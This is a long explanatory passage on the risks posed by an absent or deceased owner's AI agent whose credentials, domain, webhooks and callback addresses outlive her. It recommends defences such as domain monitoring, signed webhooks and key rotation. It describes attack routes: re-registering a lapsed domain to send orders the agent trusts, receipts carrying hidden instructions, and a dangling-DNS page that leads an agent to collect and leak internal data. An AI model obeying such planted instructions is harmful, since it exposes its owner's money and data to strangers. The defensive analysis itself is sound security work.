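The best figures on how long neglected credentials last come from GitGuardian, a company that searches published code for secrets. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) tracks secrets that the company found in public repositories and confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% still worked in January 2026.

On those figures, about one in twelve of the secrets still working at the start of 2025 stopped working during the year. At that rate, it would take nearly eight years for half of the remainder to stop. Secrets seem to stop working at a faster rate soon after they leak. Of the valid secrets found in 2025, 23% no longer worked at the latest test, compared with 36% of those found in 2022, about three years earlier. The groups may differ in other ways, but the pattern would fit if owners mostly replace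 a leaked secret soon or not at all.

These are all leaked secrets, so the 64% may be too low or too high for the keys of an ordinary agent. A leak gives an owner a strong reason to replace a key, which suggests that unleaked keys last even longer. But people who publish their keys may be unusually careless, and some of the keys may give access to nothing worth protecting. The retest also covers only secrets that a program can check, and GitGuardian doesn't know which owners were absent. It sells tools for finding and managing secrets, so it gains from alarming figures.

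In a separate count that concerns agents more directly, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in published configuration files for MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools. It confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. That share is far below the 64% in the retest, but the retest began with secrets already known to work. Popular setup guides had recommended pasting keys straight into MCP configuration files.

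GitGuardian attributes the delay to teams' fear of breaking something. To replace a key safely, someone has to create a new one, put it everywhere the old one was used, check that each program still runs and only then revoke the old key. If three programs share a key and the company knows about only two, the third will fail. An outage is obvious the same day, while the benefit of replacing the key, avoiding an intrusion, is hard to see. Replacement is riskier still when the person who knew where the copies were has left. In a business with no staff after the owner's death, there may be nobody to decide whether to replace the key.

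*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (2024), by Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, describes what can happen when old credentials are left active. In October 2023 intruders broke into Okta, whose software Cloudflare used for logins, and obtained some of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare replaced thousands of them but missed one token and three accounts used by software, because its staff wrongly thought they were unused. The token belonged to an integration with Moveworks, which sells an AI assistant for workplace support, and gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which held its internal wiki and bug database.

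An intruder used these credentials in mid-November to read Cloudflare's wiki and bug database, and later reached its source code. Cloudflare detected the intrusion on 23 November and ended the access the next day. It then replaced more than 5,000 credentials.

The AI assistant did nothing wrong in this case, and the intruder didn't need to persuade it because the token worked without it. Cloudflare was also a present and capable owner that had learned of the theft weeks earlier, but an absent owner could make the same mistake in reasoning about unused credentials. Revoking an unused key breaks nothing, so believing that a key is unused is a reason to revoke it first. If that belief is wrong, the failure shows what was using the key.

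### Short-lived credentials and whatever renews them

The usual remedy for keys that last too long is to replace them with credentials that expire within minutes or hours. South describes SPIFFE, a standard under which a company's own infrastructure checks which program is running, gives it a short-lived identity and replaces that identity automatically. A stolen copy would be useless within a day, and nobody would have to paste a key into a file. SPIFFE depends on control of the machines involved, so it works well inside one company but less well for an agent like Helen's, which has to prove its identity to a bank, a mail provider and an accounting service that know nothing about her server.

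An agent also needs a credential to get its first credential, a problem Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox. They recommend giving the agent a basic identity that proves only which program it is, and issuing permission to act separately, after checking the user, the policy and the particular request. If the basic identity also granted permission to act, it would work as a master key.

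When the owner is absent, the weak point is the check before each renewal. If the system checks only that the right program is running on the right machine, it will keep renewing access after the owner dies. Helen's mailbox already works this way. Short-lived access tokens reduce the risk if someone steals one, but they don't shorten the agent's own access.

Binding a token to one machine has the same limit. Google's *Best Practices* recommends DPoP, in which the application proves with each refresh that it holds a private key, so that a stolen refresh token is useless without that key. This would stop a thief who copied the token from a backup, but not a stranger who had acquired Helen's email domain and was sending orders to her agent, because the agent would make the request itself, from the right machine and with the right key.

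So at some point the chain of renewals has to depend on a person. Google lets companies that use its cloud require users to log in again after a session of 1 to 24 hours. If the user has gone, any agent using that person's login then stops within a day. Google warns developers about this and tells them not to run long jobs on a user's login. For automated work it suggests a service account, which doesn't need a user's consent, so the agent's access no longer depends on somebody being there.

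Asking the owner to renew can cut off an agent whose owner is only temporarily unavailable. Suppose Helen has to renew a credential every 90 days, leaves it to the last day and spends three weeks in hospital. There is roughly a one in four chance that the renewal falls due during her stay and her bills go unpaid. With four credentials on unrelated dates, the chance that at least one lapses rises to about two in three. Putting all four on the same date lowers it to one in four again, and a warning two months ahead would nearly eliminate the risk, provided it goes to an inbox that Helen reads herself.

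More frequent renewal isn't always safer. Someone who has to approve the same agent every week will soon approve it without looking, or find a way to automate the approval. The interval should depend on what the credential can do. Under Helen's cap of £2,000 a month, her agent could spend about £6,000 after her death if its payment credential had to be renewed every 90 days, and £24,000 if it had to be renewed once a year. A credential that only reads exchange rates could reasonably go much longer between renewals.

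## Keeping control of domain names and the email addresses on them

Unlike most of the keys on Helen's list, the registration for marshbooks.example expires. Her agent obeys any email from that domain, so keeping control of the agent depends on paying a small annual renewal fee.

After a missed payment, several weeks usually pass before a stranger can register the domain, and the owner can still get it back for most of that time. If nobody is going to renew it, those weeks are also the time to stop the agent from trusting it.

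### From expiry to release

Each ending, such as .com or .uk, has a registry, the organisation that keeps the master list of names under it. The registrant is the registrar's customer, in this case Helen. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, sets minimum rules for generic endings such as .com and .org, while countries set their own for endings such as .uk.

Under ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* (2024), a registrar may delete a generic domain at any time after it expires. Many registrars wait, because registries give them time to collect a late renewal. Nominet, the UK's registry, allows 45 days for the generic endings it operates, according to its *Domain Lifecycle*. Deletion starts a 30-day redemption period, during which the registrant can still recover the domain. After a further five days of pending deletion, during which nobody can recover it, anyone can register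 the domain.

release date = expiry date + renewal grace (0 to 45 days) + 30 days + 5 days

A domain therefore becomes available to register between 35 and 80 days after it expires. If Helen's domain expired on 1 March and her registrar deleted it the same day, a stranger could register it on 5 April. If the registrar waited the full 45 days, the stranger could register it on 20 May.

| Stage | Length | Who can keep the domain | Email on the domain |
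|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal grace | 0 to 45 days | The registrant, through the registrar | Stops before deletion |
| Redemption | 30 days | The registrant, only through the registrar that deleted it | Off |
| Pending deletion | 5 days | Nobody | Off |
| After release | No limit | Whoever registers it first | Under the new holder's control |

In a normal lapse, Helen's email would stop working at least 35 days before a stranger could register the domain and turn email back on. ICANN requires registrars to interrupt a domain's DNS for at least the last eight days before deletion, or from expiry if they delete it sooner, and the registry keeps the DNS off during the redemption period.

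A living owner would soon notice that no mail was arriving. If Helen has died, her clients will get error messages, but they may not know that she had an agent. The agent will find no new mail, as it might in a quiet week, and will keep paying the scheduled bills.

The public registration record can also mislead a relative who looks up the domain. When a generic domain expires, the registry typically renews it for a year automatically, and the registrar can reverse the renewal during a grace period. The record can therefore show an expiry date almost a year away even if nobody has paid. The registrar's account page is a better guide.

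### Who can renew and who gets the warning

ICANN gives the right to renew or redeem an expired domain to whoever was entitled to renew it just before it expired. During redemption, that person has to go through the registrar that deleted the domain, because the registry blocks transfers to another registrar. Redemption also tends to cost more than renewal, typically $70 to $200 or more according to *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks*, a post by the Python Package Index, the main public library of Python software.

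Registrars must send at least two reminders before a domain expires, about a month and about a week ahead, and another within five days after expiry if nobody has renewed it. ICANN says all of them go to the registrant's email address in the domain's contact data. For Helen, that is the mailbox on marshbooks.example. At GoDaddy, a large registrar, email on an expired domain stops on the fifth day, according to its *Standard domain expiration timeline*. The last required reminder could therefore arrive just before the mailbox stops working, or not arrive at all. ICANN recommends, but doesn't require, that registrars advise customers to give a second email address on another domain.

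Automatic renewal helps only while the payment card works. GoDaddy tries the card on the day of expiry and again 12 days later for most domains. If Helen's bank has closed her account, both attempts will fail.

A longer registration is safer, and GoDaddy sells terms of up to ten years. A term that long would prevent a stranger from registering the domain long after most of the agent's other arrangements had stopped working. But it wouldn't stop the agent, and perhaps nobody would remember what the domain was for by the time the first renewal reminder arrived.

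Registrars must normally delete a domain that the registrant doesn't renew, but ICANN makes an exception if the registrant is in bankruptcy proceedings. A failed company's liquidator may therefore be able to keep the name by contacting the registrar early. The listed exceptions don't include the death of a registrant, such as a sole trader, although ICANN can approve other exceptions.

Renewing a domain also isn't enough if someone else can get into the registrar account. In *Domijn*, Van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2026) registered test domains with ten popular sellers of .nl (Dutch) names and tried to break into their own accounts. They found relatively effective basic security but poor two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Eight of the ten sellers published the registrant's email address in the public record, and five used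 that address as the default login name.

Helen should therefore open her registrar account with an email address that doesn't depend on any domain in the account. Suppose she owned a second domain and managed it with her marshbooks.example address. If she let marshbooks.example lapse, a stranger who registered it could use that address to reset her registrar password and take the second domain too.

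### Country domains and early sales

A family currently has more time to renew an expired .uk domain than an expired .com. The UK Domain, a public information site for .uk, describes 30 days of grace, a further 60 days in which the registrant can still renew, and 5 days of pending deletion, so the name is released 95 days after expiry. Under Nominet's *UK Registry-Registrar Lifecycle Policy* (2026), .uk will switch to periods of 45, 30 and 5 days on 9 February 2027. Because registrars may delete a name before the 45 days are up, the wait could then fall from 95 days to as few as 35.

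Under the current rules, the .uk registry publishes a daily list of expired names with the exact date and time of each release, so a stranger can know in advance when a name will become available.

The Dutch registry, SIDN, holds a cancelled .nl domain for 40 days, during which only the former registrant can reinstate it. SIDN's *Mail traffic to cancelled domain names* explains that the registry can see when mail systems look up the domain's mail server, but not the messages themselves. If the lookups suggest that people are still sending genuine mail there, SIDN emails the former registrant once, on day 30. It introduced these warnings after strangers re-registered domains that the Dutch police and some care providers had cancelled, and received mail meant for those organisations.

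*Data breach prevention for all 6.2 million .nl domain names*, by Wullink, Müller and colleagues, describes two pilots in 2021 that monitored 25,631 cancelled domains and sent 1,408 warnings. Former registrants then reinstated five of the domains they had been warned about, or 0.4%, compared with 0.2% of all .nl domains held at the time. Five is too few to show that the warnings worked, and reinstatement wasn't their purpose, since a registrant could also tell contacts to stop using the old address. Most of these registrants were presumably still around to read an email, so a warning to an absent owner would probably achieve even less.

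Some country registries offer a shorter recovery period or none, and others sell expired names themselves. The registry for .ai, which belongs to Anguilla and is popular with AI companies, holds daily auctions, according to Mohan in *Anguilla and Identity Digital Boost .ai Revenue with Auctions and DropZone Features*.

Registrars may also sell a generic domain before they would otherwise delete it. GoDaddy lists many expired domains for auction on day 26. The registrant can still renew until day 29, even if somebody has bid. From day 30, an active bid blocks renewal, and on day 43 the winner becomes the registrant. So Helen could lose the right to renew on day 30, five days before the earliest normal release. A family or liquidator who doesn't know which rules apply should try to renew before the domain expires, or at least within the first 30 days afterwards.

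### Who buys lapsed domains

Old domain names are in demand. Infoblox, a company that sells DNS security services, counted about 65,000 re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026, 50,400 of them under generic endings. Previously registered names made up nearly 20% of new registrations overall and 24.5% of those under .com. Specialist services watch for expiring domains and try to register them for customers the moment the registry releases them.

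Infoblox identified re-registered domains by comparing the creation date in the public record with its own history of each name. The date changes when a registry releases a domain and someone registers it again. A domain sold before deletion keeps its old date, so the count leaves out auction sales like GoDaddy's. It also misses some country domains, because many of their registries don't publish creation dates. More than 65,000 domains a day must therefore pass to new holders.

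Most of these buyers may have no interest in the previous owner. Some are investors who hope to resell the name, and some are security researchers who want to keep it away from criminals. Infoblox couldn't work out how many of the domains each kind of buyer bought, because a parked domain looks much the same whoever owns it.

Criminals do use some re-registered domains. In *Echoes of the Past*, Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues ran a detection system called EchoLoc for 32 days in July and August 2025 and found 1.5 million re-registrations. Infoblox's business customers looked up about 66,000 of these domains after they changed hands, and the researchers identified 9,171 of those (13.9%) as malicious. Just over 5,300 of the malicious domains were already on Infoblox's lists of dangerous domains. A classifier identified the other 3,841 from each website's screenshot, its code and a language model's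 assessment. In tests on domains that a security professional had labelled, about 95% of the classifier's malicious verdicts were correct.

The 9,171 figure is weak evidence of how often strangers use old domains to impersonate their former owners. Of the 3,841 newly discovered malicious sites, 3,039 were in the gambling category, and their operators probably wanted the old sites' visitors and search ranking. EchoLoc also dropped domains that still had no site after a week, so it could miss a person who wanted to send orders to Helen's agent, since that requires a mailbox but no website.

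Infoblox reports that nearly 20% of registrations are re-registrations, while EchoLoc, by Muzammil and colleagues, puts the share at 1.04%. The figures differ mainly because the studies use different denominators. EchoLoc divides by 144.6 million registration records, or about 4.5 million a day. Infoblox's figures imply only about 325,000 new registrations a day (65,000 divided by 0.2), roughly a fourteenth as many. EchoLoc describes its records as new registrations, but many of them probably aren't.

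The daily counts are much closer, at 46,600 for EchoLoc and 65,000 for Infoblox a year later. The counts aren't independent, because Infoblox staff worked on both studies. Neither study reports the share of lapsed domains that someone re-registers, which Helen's family would need to estimate the risk to her domain.

Getting a domain back can be expensive. Infoblox missed the renewal of one of its own internal domains, and the new owner asked for $40,000. Infoblox declined, and the price has since risen above $52,000. A former holder can file a complaint under the UDRP, the standard procedure for disputes over generic domains, which costs about $1,500 to $2,000. According to United Nations University, the complainant must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to their trademark, that the new holder has no legitimate rights in it, and that the new holder registered it and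 is using it in bad faith. A one-person business may have no trademark, and the new holder can argue that the name was available to anyone. While the complaint is pending, the agent will keep trusting the domain unless someone changes its instructions.

### What email checks prove

Forging the sender's address on an email is easy, so mail systems use three standard checks. All of them rely on records that the domain's holder publishes in DNS.

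SPF is a list of the servers that may send mail for the domain. DKIM adds a digital signature to each message, and the receiving system checks the signature against a public key in the domain's DNS records. DMARC links those results to the sender address the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner state how receivers should treat mail that fails. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current version of the standard, describes it as a way for the domain's owner to "enable validation of the domain's use".

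These checks can stop a stranger from forging Helen's address while she controls marshbooks.example. If the stranger later registers the domain, they also control its DNS records, so they can list their own server for SPF, publish their own key for DKIM and set their own DMARC policy. Their email to the agent then passes all three checks, and the sender's address is genuine.

SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks show that whoever controls the domain today authorised the message, but not that the same person controlled it last year, because the records carry no history. An allowlist entry for marshbooks.example fails for that reason, and enforcing the checks more strictly won't help. If Helen never set up DKIM and the stranger does, the stranger's mail might even look more trustworthy than hers did.

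Old DNS records can create the same problem on a domain whose owner never let it lapse. Microsoft's MSN service once ran a site at marthastewart.msn.com, and a DNS record made that address an alias for a separate domain, msnmarthastewartsweeps.com. The separate domain expired, but the alias stayed. Kaspersky's *How spammers exploit hijacked corporate domains* recounts that attackers registered the expired name in 2022. ThreatDown's *Check your DNS! Abandoned domains used to bypass spam checks* explains that marthastewart.msn.com inherited the SPF record of the expired domain, so the attackers could add their own servers to that record and send spam from the msn.com address that passed the SPF check. An agent that trusted every address under msn.com could have accepted that mail. Owners should look for aliases to lapsed domains in their own DNS records, and allowlist exact addresses where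 they can.

People, like allowlists, can keep trusting a domain after someone else has registered it. *The Abandoned Side of the Internet* (Schlamp, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2014) describes how this happened to LinkTel, a company that had stopped trading and let its domain expire. An attacker registered the domain and used an email address on it to claim the company's blocks of internet addresses. A network provider apparently accepted the email address as proof of ownership, and the attacker used the blocks for months to send spam and host websites. When the real owner revived the business, the provider at first refused to act because the owner couldn't disprove the attacker's claim.

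An agent needs to check something that doesn't come with the domain. One option is a signing key that Helen keeps on her device, with the matching public key in the agent's settings instead of in DNS. A stranger who bought the domain couldn't sign orders. Her family probably couldn't either, so they would have to stop the agent through the server or the providers. The agent could also confirm any new payee or change of bank details through a different channel. That is less trouble day to day, but the second channel must not depend on the same domain.

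Recording the DKIM key that Helen's mail provider uses would be less reliable. Providers may replace these keys for ordinary security reasons, and an owner who got a false alarm each time would soon ignore the alarms.

### Logging in as the former owner

A stranger who controls the domain may be able to log in to the accounts from which Helen manages the agent, so they may not need to send the agent any orders.

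Dylan Ayrey, chief executive of the security company Truffle Security, bought the domain of a defunct startup and used it to create Google accounts with former employees' addresses. He reports in *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*, published in January 2025, that he couldn't read their old email. But he could use "Sign in with Google" to get into their old accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion and Zoom, as well as in personnel systems that held tax documents, pay records and social security numbers.

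When someone signs in this way, Google sends the service several facts about the user, including the email address and the domain that hosts the account. If the service identifies users only by these two, a re-created account matches the old one. Many services also let anyone with an address at the company's domain join its workspace and see the list of members. A stranger who guessed one address could therefore find the others, re-create those accounts too and try them on more services.

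Ayrey found more than 100,000 domains of failed startups for sale. Assuming ten employees per startup and ten services per employee, he estimated that over 10 million accounts could be at risk. This total is a rough guess because he tested only one domain, but with that domain the method worked on several major services.

Google also sends a user identifier, the "sub" field, which is supposed to stay the same for as long as the account exists and to be different for a new account with the same address. A service that compared it with the identifier it had stored would detect that the account was new. Ayrey argues that services can't rely on it, and quotes an engineer at a large technology company who said that the identifier changed in about 0.04% of Google logins. At that company, this affected hundreds of users in a week.

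Google disagrees. It closed Ayrey's report in October 2024 as something it wouldn't fix, then reopened it in December and paid him $1,337. He says Google told him it was working on a fix. But in SecurityWeek's *Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*, Google says that no fix is necessary, because the sub field "is the immutable identifier that the researcher is calling for", and that it has no evidence that the field changes. Google has updated its documentation to tell developers always to use sub, never the email address, as a user's unique identifier. Google blames the exposure on companies that shut down without deleting their accounts at other services.

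Both explanations could be partly right. If a company deletes an employee's Google account and later creates another with the same address, the employee will log in with a new identifier even though Google never changed the old one. That might explain some of the 0.04%. The same thing happens when a stranger re-creates a dead person's account, and the service can't distinguish the two cases by the identifier alone.

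When the email address matches but the identifier doesn't, a service could ask for another proof of identity instead of ignoring the change or locking the user out. By the engineer's figure, that would add a step to one login in 2,500. Google's documentation leaves the decision to each service, so an owner can't assume that every service on the list compares identifiers.

Passwords don't solve the problem, because a service usually sends the reset link to the user's email address. If Helen opened her model provider, cloud and payment accounts with her work address, a stranger who registered marshbooks.example could try to reset the passwords on all three. With the cloud account they could change the agent's instructions directly, and with the payment account they might be able to raise the £2,000 cap. Two-factor login would make this much harder, unless the second factor also goes to the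 lapsed domain.

Anyone who plans to give up a domain should therefore first move or close the accounts that use it. SIDN's *Used domain names are valuable* advises registrants to make sure that no online account still uses an old address, and to consider keeping the domain, which SIDN says costs a few euros a year. That is little compared with the harm a stranger could do, so a family who can't be sure they have found every account should keep paying.

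### Withdrawing trust before the domain changes hands

Services that rely on email addresses can also watch for lapsing domains. PyPI, where programmers publish Python software, introduced such a check in June 2025. A stranger who took over a PyPI account could add malicious code to packages that other people install. This happened to at least one project in 2022, through an expired email domain.

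PyPI now checks the status of its users' email domains every day. If a domain enters redemption, PyPI stops treating addresses on it as verified and won't send password resets to them. By August 2025 it had withdrawn verification from more than 1,800 addresses, about 1,500 of them in the first round. Most of those domains may never have attracted an attacker, so this total doesn't measure how many takeovers PyPI prevented.

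The same check would suit an agent's allowlist. After a normal lapse, a generic domain spends 30 days in redemption and then five in pending deletion before release. A program that checks more often than every 35 days will catch the domain in one of these stages. One that checks every 40 days could miss both and next check after a stranger has registered the domain, when it looks active again. A program that recognises only redemption must check more often than every 30 days.

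Daily checks are still better. A check on the last day of pending deletion would be soon enough to stop the agent from trusting the domain, but too late for Helen to recover it. A daily check would give her nearly the whole redemption period to recover it. If a daily check failed, the next would run a day later, whereas one failure on a 30-day schedule would create a 60-day gap.

The check must run independently of the agent's schedule. An agent that runs once a quarter and checks its domains only then could miss an entire lapse. The agent could also record each domain's creation date and check on every run whether it has changed. After a normal lapse and re-registration the date will be different, even if the agent has been idle for a year. Comparing dates won't work for country domains whose registries don't publish them, and the 35-day rule doesn't hold where the registry sets a shorter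 recovery period.

False alarms would do very little harm, because a domain's email doesn't work while it is in redemption, so the agent loses no genuine orders by ignoring it. The agent shouldn't start trusting the domain again just because it has become active, since that happens both when Helen redeems it and when a stranger registers it. If the creation date hasn't changed, she probably redeemed it, but she should confirm that through another channel.

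Neither check detects a sale before deletion. If GoDaddy auctions Helen's domain, the winner becomes the registrant on day 43. The domain never enters redemption, and its creation date stays the same. PyPI doesn't look for transfers of domains that haven't expired because it assumes the two parties arranged them, but an absent owner whose registrar auctions an expired domain hasn't arranged anything with the buyer.

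A program could catch many of these sales by comparing the domain's DNS records with a saved copy. At GoDaddy the website and email stop working on day five, more than five weeks before the auction winner takes over, so comparing them weekly would be enough to catch the sale in time. The program would also raise an alarm whenever Helen changed her mail provider, but she could approve the change. A private sale is harder to catch, because a new holder can take over in a day or leave the old records in place at first.

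The same monitoring can cover the other domains on an agent's list, such as the sites it reads and the destinations it may send data to. Researchers exploited an expired destination domain in Salesforce's agent product.

### Phone numbers and account names

An agent that takes instructions by text message or chat app and recognises its owner by phone number has much the same weakness, because phone companies give disconnected numbers to new customers. Helen's family might cancel her mobile contract in the first week to save money. The next customer with that number could then receive the agent's questions and payment alerts, and the agent could take a reply as an order from Helen, even if the customer had innocently answered "yes" to a message they didn't understand. Ayrey suggests that services ask for a text-message code before they reset a password, but this helps only until the number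 passes to someone else. The number should come off the agent's allowlist, and off every account that uses it for login codes, before anyone cancels the contract.

Account names can change hands too. Some services let a new user take a name after its holder gives it up, and display names often aren't unique. An allowlist should therefore record the permanent user ID behind the name. The agent in Shapira and colleagues' study at first caught the Discord impostor by checking this ID. The ID protects against a new account with Helen's name, but not against someone who gets into her old account. If she opened that account with her marshbooks.example address, whoever registers the domain can request a new password.

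## Securing webhooks, callback addresses and permitted destinations

If a stranger gets control of an address the agent uses, the harm depends on which way the data travels. Messages to Helen's webhook start the agent, login codes go to her callback endpoint, and the agent sends data out to permitted destinations such as the accounting service.

| Address | What a stranger gains | Who can change or delete it |
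|---|---|---|
| Webhook that starts the agent | Can start the agent by knowing the address, if nothing checks the sender; receives the supplier's messages by taking the address over | The account holder at the sending service can stop the messages; whoever runs the agent's server can close the address |
| Callback endpoint | Login codes, and perhaps access to the account of the person logging in | Whoever manages the application's registration with the login provider |
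| Permitted destination | Any data the agent sends there | Whoever manages the allowlist |

Whoever controls the DNS records for a webhook, callback address or permitted destination can point its hostname somewhere else, and the cloud provider can shut down the machine behind it. But the address stays in the agent's settings, or in those of the company it connects to, until someone with a login there removes it.

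### Checking that a message is genuine

A webhook's address is a poor secret, because it ends up in logs, emails and settings pages. The usual protection is a shared secret, a long random string that both the sender and the agent's server store. The sender uses this string to calculate a short code, called a signature, from each message and sends the code with the message. If the sender included the string itself, anyone who saw one message in a log could forge others.

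Zapier's *Verify signatures*, a guide from a company that connects web applications, follows a common specification called Standard Webhooks. Under it, the signature covers the message's ID, the time and the body:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret, ID + "." + timestamp + "." + body)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard calculation whose result changes completely if the secret or the text changes even slightly. Nobody can feasibly work out the secret from the result.

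Suppose Helen's supplier sends a receipt at 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. The ID is `msg_118`, and the timestamp, which counts seconds since the start of 1970, is `1796119200`. The body is `{"receipt":118,"amount":40}`. The agent's server then checks the message:

1. It reads the ID, timestamp and signature from the headers, the labelled lines that come before the body. If one is missing, or if the server has no secret stored, it rejects the message.
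2. It compares the timestamp with its own clock, which shows 10:00:02. Many systems allow a difference of five minutes, so the message passes.
3. It joins the ID, timestamp and body exactly as they arrived, and calculates its own signature with the stored secret.
4. It compares the two signatures. They match, so someone with the secret signed exactly this text.
5. It looks for `msg_118` in a list of recent IDs. The ID isn't there, so the server adds it and starts the agent.

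If someone had changed the amount from 40 to 4,000 on the way, or changed the timestamp, the signatures in step 4 would differ. The comparison should take the same time however many characters match, so that an attacker can't work out the signature piece by piece from how quickly the server rejects each guess.

Svix, which sells webhook software, points out that an exact copy of a genuine message has a valid signature. Someone who captured the receipt could send it again and have the agent process it twice. A copy that arrives at 10:30 fails the time check, and one that arrives at 10:03 fails because the server has already seen its ID. Svix suggests keeping IDs for five to ten minutes. Ten is safer if the server also accepts future timestamps, because messages from a supplier whose clock runs five minutes fast stay acceptable for ten minutes. Pogorelec reports that Arrakis found unsigned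 webhooks on about a quarter of dormant agents, and also found agents that accepted a used request again.

Step 3 often causes trouble for owners. If the server's software rewrites the message body before the check, a single changed space makes a genuine message fail. An owner in a hurry may then turn the check off.

Unlike the email checks, a webhook signature doesn't depend on DNS. If the supplier goes out of business and a stranger registers its domain, the stranger doesn't get the signing secret. But a stranger who gets into an account at the sending service can make it send messages with valid signatures. A valid signature also doesn't make the contents safe. If the supplier scans and sends a receipt with instructions hidden in its text, the receipt passes every check.

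If Helen's receiving address lapses, the supplier will send her clients' receipts to whoever takes it over. A sender can reduce the damage by leaving the contents out of the notice. When a model finishes a long job, for example, the notice described in OpenAI's *Webhook Events* contains the result's ID but not its text. A stranger who received the notice would still need the API key to fetch the result.

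### When nobody can replace the secret

To replace a webhook secret, someone logs in to the sending service to create a new one, then logs in to the agent's server to store it. The messaging service Sent allows for a delay between the two steps. According to its *Verifying Webhook Signatures*, Sent puts two signatures on each message for 24 hours after the change, and the server should accept either.

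If Helen dies and nobody has both logins, the old secret still works. The supplier's receipts keep starting the agent, and anyone with a copy of the secret, such as a former assistant who helped set it up, can start it too.

A relative with access only to the sending account might try to lock the assistant out by creating a new secret there. But the agent's server would still have only the old secret, so a day later it would start rejecting the supplier's genuine messages while continuing to accept the assistant's forgeries. Deleting the webhook at the sending service has a similar result, since the assistant can send messages straight to the server.

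A relative with access to the server is in a much better position, because closing the receiving address blocks every sender. Deleting the stored secret may also work. Sent's sample code rejects every message when it finds no secret, but other software might skip the check instead. Whoever deletes the secret should then send an unsigned test message, ideally while the agent is stopped, and check that the server rejects it.

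The secret can also get lost while the business is still running. OpenAI shows a new signing secret only once, and Zapier tells users who didn't save theirs to delete the webhook and create another. Anyone who rebuilds Helen's server from a backup that lacks the secret would need her login at the sending service to get a new one. Without that login, the agent stops receiving receipts, which is inconvenient but safe.

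### Names that still point to a cancelled server

Helen's family can pay for marshbooks.example every year and still lose control of an address on it. Suppose the callback endpoint is at agent.marshbooks.example, and a DNS record makes that name an alias for marshagent.azurewebsites.net, an address she rents from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. After her death, her executor keeps the domain but cancels the cloud account to save money, leaving the alias in place. If another Azure customer can create an application called marshagent, everything sent to agent.marshbooks.example will go to that customer.

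Microsoft calls this a dangling DNS record. It resembles the alias that let spammers use an msn.com address, except that it points to a name owned by a cloud company, which a new customer may be able to claim without buying a domain.

Checks that catch a re-registered domain miss a dangling record, because the domain's creation date and DNS records stay the same and only the customer behind the cloud address has changed. To find dangling records, someone has to compare each alias with the resources still in the owner's cloud account, which is impossible if the account has closed and nobody kept a list.

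The executor should delete the DNS record before cancelling the server. If nobody can log in to change the DNS records, it may be worth switching the agent off and paying to keep the cloud address for a few more months.

An agent that accepts anything under its owner's domain would also accept a page on the stranger's server. *Dangling DNS* (Bachu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent summarises such a page, follows instructions hidden in it, collects internal data and writes the results back where the attacker can read them. The post was written for Akamai, an internet company that sells a product for finding dangling records. The final step requires an agent that puts its output into the page, which many agents wouldn't do, but the earlier steps only require an agent that reads the page and has access to something valuable.

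### What cloud providers have changed

Azure's older addresses are a customer-chosen name followed by azurewebsites.net, so anyone can guess them and request them again. Newer ones can include 16 extra characters and the region, as in contoso-a6gqaeashthkhkeu.eastus-01.azurewebsites.net. Microsoft says that nobody outside the customer's organisation can re-create such an address, so an outsider can't take over a dangling DNS record that points to it.

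Redmond Magazine (2026) reported in January that Microsoft had extended these addresses to Azure Functions and Logic Apps, which people often use to receive webhooks. According to replies in a Microsoft forum thread, *Azure App Service secure hostname* (Hitarth17, 2026), Azure's website had stopped offering the old format for new applications by July, but customers could still get it through command-line tools.

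Existing applications keep their old addresses. The owner can copy an application to a new one with a safer address, but then has to update every service that uses the old address. If the owner is absent, the agent will probably remain at the old address.

Azure has two protections for older addresses. When a customer deletes an application, Microsoft reserves its name for that customer's organisation, but promises only "some time" to clean up. The customer can also add a DNS record containing a verification code. While that record exists, other Azure customers can't attach the customer's domain name to their own applications without adding their own code to the customer's DNS. Helen could add this record today.

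Amazon Web Services (AWS) has had the same problem with buckets, the named containers in its S3 storage service. *General purpose bucket naming rules* warns that after a customer deletes an ordinary bucket, another customer can create one with the same name and may receive requests meant for the old one. Suppose Helen's agent saves a copy of the accounts to a bucket every month. If her executor deletes the bucket but leaves the agent running, a stranger who creates a bucket with that name could receive the next copy.

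In March 2026 AWS introduced bucket names that include the customer's account number (AWS, *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets*, 2026). No other account can ever create a bucket with such a name. Customers have to choose this format when they create a bucket. Existing buckets are unaffected (heise, *AWS S3*), and AWS recommends emptying those and keeping them. An empty bucket costs very little, but somebody has to keep the account open, and executors usually close accounts.

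### Login codes sent to the wrong address

When Helen registered the agent's software with her mail provider, she listed its callback addresses, which OAuth documents call redirect URIs. The provider sends login codes only to addresses on that list.

Checking callback addresses against a list works well against a stranger who uses their own address. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues), the internet standards body's current advice, requires providers to compare the addresses character by character, with an exception for programs running on the user's own machine. But if a stranger takes over an address already on the list, it still matches. Wildcard entries are riskier. If the list accepts every name under marshbooks.example, one dangling DNS record anywhere on the domain is enough to let a stranger take over a permitted address.

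Sophos' *Azure Redirect URI Takeover Vulnerability* describes how researchers at Secureworks, a security company, demonstrated the danger with Microsoft logins. An employee receives a link to Microsoft's real login page. The link contains a callback address that the employee's company has given up and the attacker has claimed. When the employee logs in, Microsoft sends the code to the attacker, and the employee sees no error. Checking the login page's address before typing a password would reveal nothing wrong.

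The attacker then tries to exchange the code for an access token and perhaps a refresh token. An application that runs on a server normally has to present its own secret to make this exchange. Lodderstedt and colleagues say this requirement makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because the attacker may be able to pass the stolen code through the genuine application. Applications on phones and in browsers lack this protection.

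This attack works only if somebody logs in. The refresh token that Helen's agent already has doesn't pass through the callback endpoint, so a stranger who takes over the address won't receive it. If Helen worked alone and has died, there may be no new login to steal unless her executor gets into her mail account and tries to reconnect the agent. The danger is greater in a company where one employee set up an agent for fifty colleagues and then left, since any of the fifty could follow the link.

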